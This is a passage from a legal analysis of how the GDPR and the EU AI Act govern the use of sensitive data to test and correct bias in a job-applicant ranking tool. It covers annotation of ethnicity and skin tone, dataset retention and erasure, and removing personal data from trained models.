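The Court of Justice has developed the test of strict necessity in cases on the right to data protection. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court found that publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients online was unnecessary because the legislature could have chosen a less intrusive measure that still served its aims. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive on retaining telephone and internet data, partly because the rules did not limit the interference with fundamental rights precisely enough. Van Bekkum derives three requirements for providers from this case law.

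Providers have to define the test more precisely than "making the tool fair". The company should be able to name the groups, the type of job and the error it wants to measure, such as the rate at which the tool rejects qualified applicants for office work. Providers must also choose the least intrusive method that works. If data on a few hundred applicants is enough for the test, the company should not record the ethnic origin of all 7,000. Providers should also work quickly, because the risk of a data breach grows the longer they keep the data.

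The first demand is the hardest to meet. A statistician can measure a difference in error rates, but a court decides whether that difference is discrimination, considering the context and any justification. The company cannot prove in advance that a measurement will prevent unlawful treatment. If authorities demanded such proof, Article 4a would be almost useless. A workable standard would require a plausible reason to suspect bias against a specific group and a test that could confirm or refute it. The company could usually give such a reason for a hiring tool trained on employers' past decisions.

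### Whether "correction" includes training

Suppose the test shows that the tool wrongly rejects too many applicants from the minority. The company could correct this during training by giving those applicants' records more weight, adding records from the same group, or penalising the model for unequal error rates. Each method uses ethnic origin to change the model, which goes further than measuring its results.

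The text supports reading Article 4a(1) as allowing providers to use sensitive data in training datasets to correct bias. It covers "correction" as well as detection, and Article 10(2)(g) requires providers to prevent and mitigate bias. The amended Article 10(1) also lists Article 4a(1) among the quality criteria for training, validation and testing datasets. Article 10(6) limits those criteria to testing datasets when a system does not involve training a model, and this limit would be unnecessary if Article 4a(1) never applied to training data.

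Condition (e) requires the company to delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias, so it cannot build a tool that needs every new applicant's ethnic origin to adjust their score. Such a tool could also break equality law by treating people differently because of their origin. Weighting the training records is easier to defend because the finished model does not need data on anyone's ethnicity.

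Continuous monitoring is difficult for the same reason. Van Bekkum thinks the legislature intentionally excluded it from Article 10(5) so that providers would not process sensitive data throughout a system's life. The position is less clear for deployers under Article 4a(2), which mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, an employer might hire the people a tool ranks highly, and their records then become training data. This feedback loop develops only while the tool is in use, so a single test before release would not find it. A deployer could reasonably run separate tests at intervals, each with its own justification and deletion date, but a permanent register of applicants' ethnic origins would be hard to reconcile with condition (e).

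### Whether researchers can use Article 4a

The permission in Article 4a applies to providers and deployers, and a university team that trains a ranking model only for a paper is probably neither. It is not a provider because it releases no system. It does use a system under its own authority, as a deployer does, but the research exclusion in Article 2(6) takes the model outside the Act, so the team can hardly rely on the Act's permission.

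Strangely, a dating app may process ethnic data to examine its recommendations, but scientists who study the same kind of bias may not, at least under this article. The public interest in recital 9 also applies to their work, so a court could interpret the permission broadly, but a team cannot count on that. The EDPB and EDPS insist on reading exceptions to the Article 9 ban narrowly, and when the legislature extended this one in 2026, it named the new beneficiaries and left researchers out.

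The research exclusion does not cover commercial products. A team that licenses a company's ranking tool and runs applications through it uses a high-risk system under its own authority, so it is arguably a deployer and can rely on Article 4a(2). Researchers who audit commercial tools may therefore have a permission that researchers who build their own models lack.

Another difficulty is that Article 4a(2) might not cover the university if it published its trained model. The article refers to providers of "models", but the Act defines providers only in relation to AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and a model that ranks job applicants is not general-purpose. The legislature may have wanted to include the developers of such specialised models, or it may have overlooked the definition.

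An authority will probably accept that the company can rely on Article 4a(1) while developing its tool, but even the company's position is uncertain. The company becomes a provider only when it releases the tool, so the permission, read literally, would begin only after the company should have corrected the bias. The AI Act's articles on sandboxes and real-world testing mention "prospective providers", but Article 4a does not. However, under recital 9, providers are expressly meant to work on bias in preparation for their duties, and Article 10 governs the data used to develop a system. Excluding development would defeat the purpose of Article 4a(1).

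The university should use a national research exception or explicit consent for its own model. It can still adopt the six conditions voluntarily. They would serve as safeguards under Article 89 of the GDPR and help show that the team took no more sensitive data than it needed.

### What the data protection authorities requested

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have extended the permission to process sensitive data beyond high-risk systems and relaxed the standard for doing so. The processing would only have had to be "necessary" for high-risk systems, and "necessary and proportionate" in all other cases. In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle and made requests about its limits. They accepted that a test exposes some people's sensitive data, but considered that undetected bias could harm many more people once a system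 was in use. They also agreed that no list of high-risk systems could include every harmful one.

| Request by the EDPB and EDPS | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity in every case | Both paragraphs of Article 4a require it |
| Cover only the kinds of bias listed in Article 10(2)(f) | Article 4a(2) repeats that list |
| For systems that are not high-risk, limit the permission to sufficiently serious risks | The list of harms is the only threshold |
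| Give specific examples of such systems in a recital | Recital 9 gives one, on permits and licences |
| State clearly whether the new users have a duty to test | Article 4a(2) creates no duty |

The legislature therefore accepted most of the requests. The main exception concerns how serious a bias must be. A bias qualifies under Article 4a(2) if it is likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights", and almost any unequal treatment could meet that description. For example, a shop might claim permission to use sensitive data because its recommendation system shows some customers fewer discounts. Preventing abuse then depends on the strict necessity requirement, and each controller initially judges for itself whether it meets that requirement.

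The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of processing under Article 4a. The adopted article does not mention supervision, but Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR and those authorities' powers under it intact. From December 2027, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will also be able to examine this processing, because Article 10(1) makes Article 4a(1) one of the quality criteria for datasets. The company may then have to justify the same bias test to two authorities, and the data protection authority could find that it used too much sensitive data while the AI Act authority finds that it tested too little.

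### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB could resolve several of these questions in their joint guidelines on the two laws, but the guidelines are late. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected them in early 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). But in March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that a draft for public consultation would follow in the coming months.

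At the June conference that Roccia covered, Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said the guidelines would be general but practical, with concrete examples. No draft appeared to have been published by early December. A consultation must come before the final version, so adoption by the end of 2026 now looks unlikely.

The guidelines could confirm that the permission covers development before release, identify suitable legal bases under Article 6 and give examples of strictly necessary tests. Until they do, a controller that uses sensitive data to look for bias has to answer these questions itself and record its reasons. The guidelines will not bind courts, however, and they cannot add researchers to the text of Article 4a.

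## Labelling people's characteristics

A bias test requires a group label for each applicant, but few applications contain one. The team can ask applicants for their group or have annotators or software guess it. A ranking model also needs outcome labels, such as which applicants received an interview, because it learns from examples with known answers. Each of these labels adds information about a person to the dataset. According to the CNIL's *Annotating data* (2026), labels attached to personal data are often personal data too, and a label can reveal a sensitive trait even if the source data was not in a special category.

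### Traits revealed indirectly

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022, case C-184/20), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether these words include traits that a reader has to infer. Lithuanian law required heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, including details of a spouse or partner, and an official commission had to publish much of this online. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could infer the sexual orientation of the person who declared it.

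The Court rejected the argument for a narrow reading that "concerning" implies a more direct link than "revealing". Its reasons were that the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal" and that a narrow reading would undermine the stronger protection that Article 9 provides. Publishing the partner's name therefore counted as processing special-category data. The Court took the same approach in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites. The Court added in that case that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so a guess about someone's ethnicity needs the same justification even if it is wrong.

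Read literally, these judgments could turn almost every surname and photograph into special-category data, because most of them allow a guess at ethnic origin. The Lithuanian case involved an easy deduction, and the Court did not specify how reliable a deduction has to be. For a dataset builder, the clearest dividing line between ordinary and special-category data is the label, because a column headed "ethnic origin" states what a reader of a contact list would have to deduce from the surnames. But unlabelled data can still be special-category data. In *Meta Platforms* the Court also considered it irrelevant whether the controller was looking for sensitive information, and a photograph of an applicant in a nun's habit reveals her religion without any label.

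### Three labels under Article 9

If software reads the surname Yılmaz on an application and records "Turkish origin", it assigns the applicant to an ethnic group, although the evidence shows only that the name is common in that group. Article 9 applies because the label states an identifiable person's ethnic origin. It still applies if the software stores a probability ("80 per cent Turkish") or the team replaces the name with a code it can reverse. The company could instead write fictional applications, give each one a Turkish and then a German name, and check whether its rank changes. This test needs no special-category data because the applicants are not real, but it detects only bias triggered by names.

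Skin tone is harder to classify under Article 9. For *FACET* (2023), a dataset for testing the fairness of computer vision, three annotators marked each person's perceived skin tone on a ten-point scale. They could choose several tones, because lighting changes how skin looks. The labels describe how a person's skin looked to the annotators in one photograph, and *FACET* warns against using them as a proxy for race or ethnicity. Such labels might therefore fall outside Article 9, but the CNIL names skin colour as an example of sensitive data. It recommends measuring colour values instead of annotating ethnic origin, but as a precaution for controllers who already have an Article 9 exception. Article 9 clearly applies if a team uses skin tone to sort applicants into ethnic groups. The case for applying it is weakest if the team stores the tones without names and only uses them to check whether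 software detects dark and light faces equally well.

An annotator who tags a forum post as "depressed" could mean that the text expresses low mood or that its author is ill. The second meaning makes the tag health data, even if the author never mentioned an illness, because under C-184/20 an indirect indication of someone's health is enough. Renaming the tag "sad text" would not change this if the team linked it to usernames and trained a tool to find depressed people. A topic tag such as "discusses depression" does not by itself indicate that the author is ill, because it fits a nurse's advice as well as a patient's story. If the post is about a colleague, the health data are the colleague's. The same problem arises when an annotator marks an unexplained gap in a CV as "probably illness".

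A team whose label falls under Article 9 of the GDPR needs an exception, such as explicit consent, a national research law or, when a provider is testing for bias, Article 4a of the AI Act.

### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

Article 10(2)(c) of the AI Act requires providers to govern annotation and labelling, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of annotators. This duty does not yet bind providers of applicant-ranking systems. Article 5(1)(g), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that categorise individuals from their biometric data to infer any of a list of sensitive traits. The list covers race, religion and philosophical convictions, politics, union membership, sexual orientation and sex life, but not health, age or sex.

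The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, because the data need not be able to identify someone uniquely. Biometric data can come from faces, voices, gait and typing rhythm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) exclude written text. Software that guesses ethnicity from surnames or tags posts as depressed is therefore outside this ban, although Article 9 of the GDPR still applies.

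The ban has an exception for "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets". The Commission explains that developers may need such labels to make sure a dataset represents all groups. One of its examples is labelling that prevents an algorithm from giving members of an ethnic group a lower chance of a job interview. The exception therefore allows the company to label the photographs in its training set for this purpose, but not to infer the religion of each new applicant from a video interview.

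| Practice | Ban in Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act | Article 9 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator records ethnic origin from photographs | Does not apply, because no AI system makes the inference | Applies |
| Software labels ethnic origin in lawfully acquired photographs to balance a training set | Does not apply, because of the labelling exception | Applies |
| Software infers new applicants' religion from video interviews | Applies | Applies |
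| Software sorts photographs by skin colour | Does not apply, unless the aim is to infer race | Unsettled |
| Software guesses ethnic origin from surnames | Does not apply, because names are not biometric data | Applies |

The distinction between skin colour and race is the least stable part of the table. Under the guidelines, a system that claims to deduce race from a voice is illegal, while one that sorts people by skin or eye colour is not. A vendor could exploit this by renaming its racial categories as skin tones. The Future of Privacy Forum questions how the ban will apply to systems that avoid an explicit inference but allow similar results. An authority should examine how the customer uses the categories as well as what they are called. The guidelines do not bind courts, which may draw the line elsewhere.

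Counting people by demographic group may also fall under the ban, which covers only the categorisation of individuals. The European Commission lists software that estimates age, gender or ethnicity from bodily features as an example of individual categorisation, because it assigns each person a category before counting them. The Future of Privacy Forum seems to treat such software as group analysis, which would place it outside the ban.

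Whether a dataset was "lawfully acquired" depends partly on the GDPR, because Recital 30 of the AI Act refers to datasets acquired in line with EU or national law. Photographs that the company scraped without a legal basis would not qualify, and photographs that the university handed over for an incompatible purpose most probably would not either. If the company breached the GDPR during collection, it could therefore lose the exception and face the AI Act's highest fines. Even if the photographs were lawfully acquired, a label for ethnic origin is new special-category data and needs its own exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

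The AI Act bans some biometric inferences that Article 9(2) of the GDPR would allow, for instance with explicit consent. The two laws do not strictly conflict, because the GDPR permits the processing without requiring it, and a controller can obey both by not making the inference. The Commission also sees the ban as narrowing the processing that the GDPR would otherwise allow. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, sees an unresolved conflict.

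Two further rules affect developers who label faces or voices. A system intended for biometric categorisation by sensitive traits is high-risk if it is not banned, so a firm that sells such labelling software may be the provider of a high-risk system. Article 5(1)(f), which bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, has no exception for labelling. The Commission applies this ban to recruitment too. A company could have annotators mark "enthusiasm" in recorded interviews for a study, but it could not sell employers a tool that infers enthusiasm from applicants' faces.

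### Self-reported and guessed labels

The AI Act does not specify who should provide a label. Guessing the label spares applicants a sensitive question, but the guess is often wrong. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found this in *Who Gets Counted?* when they compared software's guesses with the race that North Carolina voters had reported themselves. Their main test covered 17,998 voters who described themselves as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

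| Method | Voters it labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census statistics on surnames | 99.9% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| Surnames and neighbourhood | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from 2025 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |

Claude Haiku's accuracy is misleading, because the model refused or answered "Unknown" for half the voters. Pyethnicity was right 94.1 per cent of the time when it labelled only the half it was most confident about. Claude Haiku's missing labels were disproportionately those of older Black voters, so an analysis of the labelled voters overstated the age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years, when the true gap was 4.3. Newer models may be more accurate, but a name is only limited evidence of a person's origin.

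Wrong labels make a biased tool look fairer than it is. Suppose again that the company's tool wrongly rejects 8 per cent of qualified applicants from the majority and 20 per cent from a minority. Software labels 80 per cent of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. In a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the "minority" label covers 800 members of the minority and 200 of the majority:

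0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6 per cent

The rate under the "majority" label is 10.4 per cent, so the company measures a gap of 7.2 points instead of 12. The measurement is far less accurate if the minority makes up 2 per cent of 10,000 qualified applicants. The "minority" label then covers 160 members of the minority and 1,960 of the majority. The rates under the "minority" and "majority" labels are 8.9 and 8.1 per cent, so the company measures a gap of only 0.8 points.

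Pipal and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they treated each tool's guess as the voter's race, they underestimated the gap between White and Black voters in Democratic Party registration by 36 to 65 per cent. The statistical method BIRDiE, which estimates race and the outcome together, came within 1.2 percentage points of the true gap of 52.9 points. However, BIRDiE assumes that a name is unrelated to the outcome once race and place of residence are known. A hiring tool that penalises foreign-sounding names violates this assumption.

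Marriage can also make surnames a less reliable guide to race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) compared guesses of race with self-reports in six US states. A method using surname, first name and neighbourhood was right for 64.8 per cent of Asian men but only 55.2 per cent of Asian women, partly because women often take a husband's surname. In North Carolina, the method was right for 10.9 per cent of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. When it used their earlier surnames, it was right for 50.6 per cent. These women also differed politically from other women of their group, and BIRDiE, a method for estimating racial disparities from such guesses, made the gender gap in party preference among Asian voters look nearly twice as large.

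Better guesses therefore require more personal data. The neighbourhood method needs the home addresses that the team dropped to minimise its dataset, and Dasanaike's correction needs women's former surnames. A common alternative is to keep only the clearest names, for instance those whose bearers belong to one group at least 90 per cent of the time. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021) shows that such a cut-off does not work equally well for all groups. For example, the cut-off keeps people named Juan but removes everyone named Lee.

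Tools that guess people's characteristics from their names can be wrong about every member of some groups. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critical review of the practice, cites a survey of nearly 20,000 people in which the tools' error rates ranged from 4.6 to 86 per cent overall and reached 100 per cent for some subgroups. Every gender tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents because none offered a suitable category.

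All these race figures come from the United States, where official statistics link surnames to race. European teams often lack such tables, so they have no reason to expect better results without a local test. That test needs self-reported ethnicity, which guessing was supposed to avoid collecting. A guessed ethnicity is also special-category data, so guessing gives the company no advantage under Article 9. For bias tests, it is usually better to ask volunteers for the information, as Sony AI did with consent for its FHIBE image dataset.

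Self-reports are not always the best measure, though. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024), people who identified as White rated their own skin as lighter than other participants with the same measured lightness rated theirs. The difference from Black participants was equivalent to 4.7 to 8.6 points on a 100-point lightness scale, depending on the colour chart. For skin tone, an instrument is therefore more consistent than either the person or an annotator. In a study of whether recruiters discriminate by name, the recruiter's guess about an applicant's identity matters more than the identity itself, so the label should reflect that perception.

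### What accuracy means for a label

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected. Article 10 of the AI Act requires datasets to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. If 1 per cent of 7,000 labels are wrong, the dataset as a whole may well satisfy Article 10, but each of the 70 applicants affected can still demand a correction. The two duties rarely conflict, because correcting a label also improves the dataset.

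The CNIL applies people's rights to labels as well as to the source data. An applicant who asks for access must receive the labels too, and the rights to rectification, erasure, objection and restriction also cover them, unless an exception applies. The right to take data elsewhere covers a label only if the applicant provided it and the controller relies on consent or a contract. Correcting a label in the main table may not be enough. Wang, Groth and colleagues observe that deletions often fail to reach derived features, caches and older training sets, and corrections can miss them too. The team should give each label a version number and record which copies contain it.

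Accuracy is harder to define when people dispute the category being labelled. A record can show whether an applicant received an interview, but no such record exists for ethnicity, and a person may belong to several groups or answer differently on different forms. Annotation projects often rely on agreement between annotators instead, using it as a proxy for quality. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, 2023) recommends giving difficult texts to more than one annotator, measuring how often they agree and resolving their conflicts. Agreement works as a proxy when labelling job titles in advertisements, but annotators who share a stereotype about surnames can agree on the wrong ethnicity.

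Careful annotators can disagree because they are judging different things. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to judge the skin as it appeared in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to judge skin that the sun had not reached. Both could be right about what they were judging, and clearer instructions would have told them which to record. Where doubt remains, storing a range of tones, as FACET does, is more accurate than forcing a single answer.

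A team can avoid much of the difficulty by wording labels precisely. "Two of three annotators perceived this applicant as South Asian" can be true whatever the applicant's origin, whereas "South Asian" may be false. But if the company uses the annotators' perception as the applicant's ethnicity in a bias test, the applicant should still be able to replace it with a self-description, however precisely the label is worded.

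The same advice applies to the label that the ranking model learns to predict. The CNIL wants labels to be objective and free of value judgements that could damage someone's reputation, which rules out "weak candidate". "Not invited to interview by this employer" is a fact, and it shows that the model learns employers' past decisions rather than applicants' merit. The team should remove or redefine comments such as "poor cultural fit" before using employers' files as a source of labels. The CNIL says annotation is rarely profiling, because it usually classifies data without evaluating the person. Software that scores applicants to produce training labels comes much closer to profiling.

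### Annotators' access and annotators' data

Annotators seldom need to see a whole application to label it. An annotator who codes job titles, for example, can work without names, photographs and addresses. The CNIL recommends a written procedure that assigns tasks clearly, gives access only to authorised people, logs changes and lets annotators report problems with the labels. It also recommends testing the procedure on a random sample first and checking further samples afterwards. For sensitive labels, it advises more frequent checks, encryption and, preferably, annotation within the organisation on local machines. An ethics adviser or committee can help choose the labels.

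An outside annotation firm that follows the university's instructions is normally a processor, so the two need a contract that meets the GDPR's requirements. If the firm's staff work outside the EU, the rules on international transfers apply even if they only view the applications on screen and the files stay on a European server. The university must tell applicants about such transfers. The CNIL also considers it good practice for the university to name the annotation firm and describe the annotators' working conditions, including psychological support for those who label distressing material such as posts about depression.

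Outsourcing is riskier if the company relies on Article 4a for ethnic labels, because that article forbids access by "other parties". The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, but the AI Act uses a different term and does not define it. Until the authorities clarify the point, the company should keep this labelling in-house.

Annotators are also data subjects. Their backgrounds can affect their labels, so a team checking its data for bias has reason to record those backgrounds. *Skin Deep* (2023), a study of skin tone labels, asked annotators for their own skin tone and how comfortable they felt giving it. The reported skin tones leaned towards the lighter end of each scale, which is useful to know when judging the labels. But an annotator's ethnic origin is special-category data, just as an applicant's is, and a worker may find it hard to refuse an employer's question.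 In a team of six, a table of labels by annotators' ethnicity could identify individuals. The university should ask only if it plans to analyse the answers, make the question voluntary, and store the answers apart from payroll records and the logs of each annotator's speed and errors.

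## Keeping, sharing and deleting a dataset

The two laws conflict little over how long to keep a dataset, although this is where they seem to disagree most plainly. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, the company must delete the applications when it no longer needs them, and applicants may ask for deletion sooner. Article 18 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its documentation for ten years after release, but this documentation describes the training data and generally does not include the applications themselves.

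### What providers must keep for ten years

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists the technical documentation, the documentation on quality management and the EU declaration of conformity. If an outside body assessed the system, the provider also keeps that body's decisions and the changes it approved. Training data are not on the list. For applicant-ranking tools the duty starts on 2 December 2027, so a company that releases its tool in 2028 must keep the file until 2038.

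The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the sources and main characteristics of the training data and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. It must also describe the validation and testing data, explain how it measured accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports.

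The company can write nearly all of this without identifying an applicant. It could record that it trained the tool on 7,000 applications for office jobs from forty Italian employers, that two annotators coded the job titles, and that the tool wrongly rejected 8 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another. Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* (2024) requires the company to finish the file before release and keep it up to date. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to draw up.

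| What the company holds | Part of the ten-year file? | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | Yes | After ten years |
| Error rates for each group | Yes | After ten years |
| Test logs | Yes | After ten years, but remove identifying details earlier if possible |
| The applications | No | When the company no longer needs them |
| Ethnic-origin labels used under Article 4a | No | After correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first |

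A line in a test log recording that the tool ranked application 4,812 seventeenth is personal data as long as someone can connect the number with a person. The company should log results by group where it can. If the law requires an identifiable log, the company may refuse to erase the entries that the obligation covers, but no others.

Enforcement gives the company a better reason to keep the applications themselves. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, full access to training, validation and testing datasets where the authorities need it for their tasks. The provision sets no retention period, and Article 18, which does set one, doesn't cover the datasets. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that the company has to keep them for as long as an authority could ask for them, but a duty to store thousands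 of people's applications for a decade would need clearer wording.

The company may still need the applications for a while after release, for instance to retrain the tool or investigate a complaint. It should record each reason with an end date. Matheson's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on processing of personal data* notes that the longer storage allowed for research covers only data processed solely for that purpose. The company therefore cannot use the university's retention period for its own copy.

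### One request for erasure

Suppose an applicant uploaded her old applications to the university's study and consented to their use. Two years later she withdraws her consent and asks the university to erase everything about her. By then the university has released two versions of the dataset under controlled access, and thirty research groups hold copies. One group has built a smaller dataset of career histories. Several models have been trained on the data, including the company's. The university has one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three if the request is complex.

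A person can withdraw consent without giving reasons, but must give them when objecting to processing based on a public task. The research exception in Article 17(3)(d) can release a controller from the duty to erase data, but it does not provide a legal basis for continuing to process the data, which includes storing it. Unless the university had established another basis from the start, it has to stop using her data. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent likewise contain no exemption for scientific research.

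The main task in the master copy is finding her record. If the team replaced names with codes, it can look her up in the key. If it has destroyed the key, Article 11 of the GDPR releases it from the request unless she provides something that identifies her record, such as the application itself. The team must also delete the labels and scans linked to her record. It can rarely remove a single record from a backup, so the usual solution is to let backups expire on a short schedule and keep a list of deleted record numbers. If someone restores an old backup, the team can use the list to delete those records again.

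Offering a dataset for download is also processing, so the university must withdraw both released versions. It can publish a third version without her data and keep a page listing the old version numbers, descriptions and checksums, which are short codes that identify the file a paper used. For participants whose data it holds on the basis of a public task, the university could argue for keeping the old versions in a locked archive so that others can check published results, but it cannot make that argument for someone who has withdrawn consent.

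The university cannot delete the copies held by the thirty groups, because each group is a separate controller. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the university must tell every recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and must tell the applicant who the recipients are if she asks. Each group then has to check whether it has its own grounds for keeping her record. The university can avoid arguing with each group separately if its access agreement requires deletion within a fixed time after a notice. Researchers who worked only in the university's secure environment have no copy to delete.

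If anyone could download the dataset from an open page, the university would not know whom to tell. Article 17(2) would then require it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, taking account of technology and cost, but these steps may achieve little. In 2021, Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly a thousand papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. The creators of two of these datasets, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers continued to use both, partly through derived datasets that other groups still offered.

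The German non-profit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to web images, in December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found that some links led to suspected child abuse images. In August 2024 it released a cleaned list so that people who held copies of the old one could compare the two and find what to remove, though it was up to them whether to do so.

The dataset of career histories still contains the applicant's data if each row describes one person, even without names. The group that built it can find her row only if it kept the university's record numbers. These numbers also make it easier to re-identify people, so the group should store them separately. The group can keep a table of average career lengths by occupation, provided no occupation is so rare that its row describes a single applicant.

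### When a trained model contains personal data

For the models, the university and the company first have to establish whether her data are in them. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), this varies from model to model. Models designed to provide information about the people in their training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, always involve personal data. Other models may have "absorbed" such information in their parameters even though nobody intended it.

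A model of this second kind is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They may therefore expect a publicly available model to resist more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use.

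How much a model retains about one person depends on its type. A formula that weighs thirty features of a work history, fitted to 7,000 applications, can store little about any one applicant. A nearest-neighbour model contains past applicants' records, because it ranks new applicants by comparing them with those records. A language model fine-tuned on whole CVs might complete an applicant's CV if someone typed in the person's name and first employer. The EDPB also mentions membership inference, an attack that estimates whether a person's record was in the training data. For ordinary job applications this reveals little, but for a study of disabled applicants it would reveal that the person has a disability.

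Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in a discussion paper of July 2024, arguing that merely storing a large language model does not process personal data, because the model holds fragments of words and the relations between them, not records about people. The EDPB's position is more convincing, because if a prompt can bring out someone's telephone number, it hardly matters how the model encoded it. The weakness of the EDPB's test is how much developers must prove. A single memorised CV among millions of documents can make the whole model personal data, and a series of failed attacks does not prove that a better one would also fail.

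If the company's model is anonymous, the applicant's erasure request does not cover it. If the model contains her data, she can request erasure there too, subject to the same exceptions. Universities that publish models face the same uncertainty. Oh and colleagues write that the law permits creating a research dataset, but that distributing a model trained on it may or may not be lawful. They recommend updating the data protection impact assessment throughout a project, and a university could use it to record its tests for memorised applications before releasing a model.

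### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

The applicant's withdrawal does not make earlier training unlawful. But if the university should never have given the company the data, an authority could fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to the applicants, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, what is technically and financially feasible, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

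Without such an order, the company's right to keep using the model depends on whether personal data remain in it. If they do, the authority has to assess the later use case by case. If the company relies on legitimate interest, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, partly because applicants could not have expected the later use.

A business that acquires such a model from the company must do its own checks before using it. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, and it should look more closely if the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their system complies with data protection law. This declaration is not conclusive, but an authority may take it into account.

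If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful. The company still needs a legal basis for the new applicants' CVs it feeds into the tool. This rule could reward a developer that collects data unlawfully and then removes every trace of it from the model. Authorities can still punish the developer for the training and order corrective measures, but only if they discover the breach. National law may be stricter. The EDPB points to Italy's data protection code, which bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules. This could matter to an Italian university.

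### Removing a person from a model

If the company's model contains the applicant's data and the company has no ground for refusal, the surest remedy is to delete the model and train a new one without her record. Retraining might take minutes for a small ranking model, but it can cost many millions for a large language model, so the developer of a large model is unlikely to do it for one person.

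Developers can prepare for deletion requests. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining their predictions. To delete a record, the developer then retrains only the model trained on it. On a dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch, but on ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.36 times as fast.

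Much of the research on language models concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted material. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. When the team compressed the models by storing each parameter in four bits, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Methods may have improved since, but the EDPB's July 2026 draft on web scraping still treats such deletion as difficult.

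Filters can stop a model from displaying someone's data, but the data remain in the parameters. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has reproduced their data and describe how it happened, so that the developer can repeat the problem and test a remedy. Developers could also grant erasure requests when the GDPR does not require them to. Both measures can count as voluntary safeguards in the balancing test.

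The company would also have difficulty proving that it had removed an applicant's data from the model. Two training runs on the same 7,000 applications may differ more from each other than from a run that leaves out one applicant, so comparing outputs will not show that her application was left out. A record of which applications went into each run is better evidence. For a ranking model, the company could retrain every month without the applications of anyone who has asked for erasure, and delete the old version.

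### Testing for bias after deleting the labels

Under condition (e) of Article 4a, the company must delete its data on ethnic origin once it has corrected the bias. The bias may return when the company retrains the tool six months later. The company must keep its technical documentation up to date, including how accurate the tool is for specific groups, but it no longer knows which applicants belong to which group.

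A second test straight after the correction is unproblematic, because the company can hardly call the bias corrected before it has checked. For later updates it would need a new group of applicants, which makes comparisons less precise. An equal sample of 554 qualified applicants measures the gap between two groups to within 5 percentage points at error rates near 10 per cent. If the company tests the old and new versions on different people, the uncertainties combine:

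5 × √2 ≈ 7.1 points

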